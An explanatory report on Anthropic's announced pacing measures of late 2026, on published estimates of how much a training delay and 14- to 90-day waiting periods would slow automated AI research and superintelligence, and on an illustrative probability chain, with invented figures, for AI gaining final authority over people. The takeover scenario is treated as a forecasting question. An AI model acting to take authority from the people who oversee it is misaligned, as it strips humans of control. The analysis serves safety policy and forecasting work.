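In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced two measures. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

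Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the company's six-week delay in starting training will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's research continues during the delay, so training can use better methods than would have been available in November.

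The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

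Each late model also delays its successors, so the total delay is longer than a single wait, but not much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposals fall well short of the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped to gain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that the inadequacy of 14 days left him nearly speechless.

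Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If one company pauses but an equally advanced rival doesn't, the first superintelligence may arrive just as soon.

### An illustrative calculation

Estimating when AI would take the top position requires combining forecasts for several steps. This example uses invented numbers to show the method. Each probability assumes the steps above it have happened, and each wait starts when the previous step is complete.

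| Step | Probability | All steps so far | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | 90% | 90% | 3 years | Late 2029 |
| Progress then accelerates sharply | 50% | 45% | 1 year | Late 2030 |
| The acceleration leads to superintelligence | 70% | 32% | 1 year | Late 2031 |
| AI, not people, gains final authority | 30% | 9% | 3 years | Late 2034 |

Each of the first three steps is at least 50% likely, and the fourth is less likely than that. The chance that all four ever happen is about 9%. If late 2034 were the median date in the cases where all four happen, the chance of all four happening by then would be about 4.5%.

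Each probability in the chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. Someone who gives a sharp acceleration a 50% chance today, without knowing whether AI will be able to do all AI research, has already allowed for the possibility that it won't be able to. Multiplying that 50% by a 90% chance that it will would count the same doubt twice. Repeating this mistake at every step of a long chain can make almost anything look improbable.

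When long delays are possible, adding up the median waits for each step tends to err in the other direction, giving a date that is too early. If each of two steps is equally likely to take one, three or eight years, the median wait for each is three years, which suggests six in total. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 9, 9, 11, 11 and 16 years, and their median is nine.

The chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, people might gradually hand their decisions to AI without an intelligence explosion. If that happened in a tenth of the 68% of cases where the first three steps don't all occur, the chance of AI gaining final authority would rise by about 7 percentage points, from 9% to about 16%. Most of the added cases would probably come much later than 2034.
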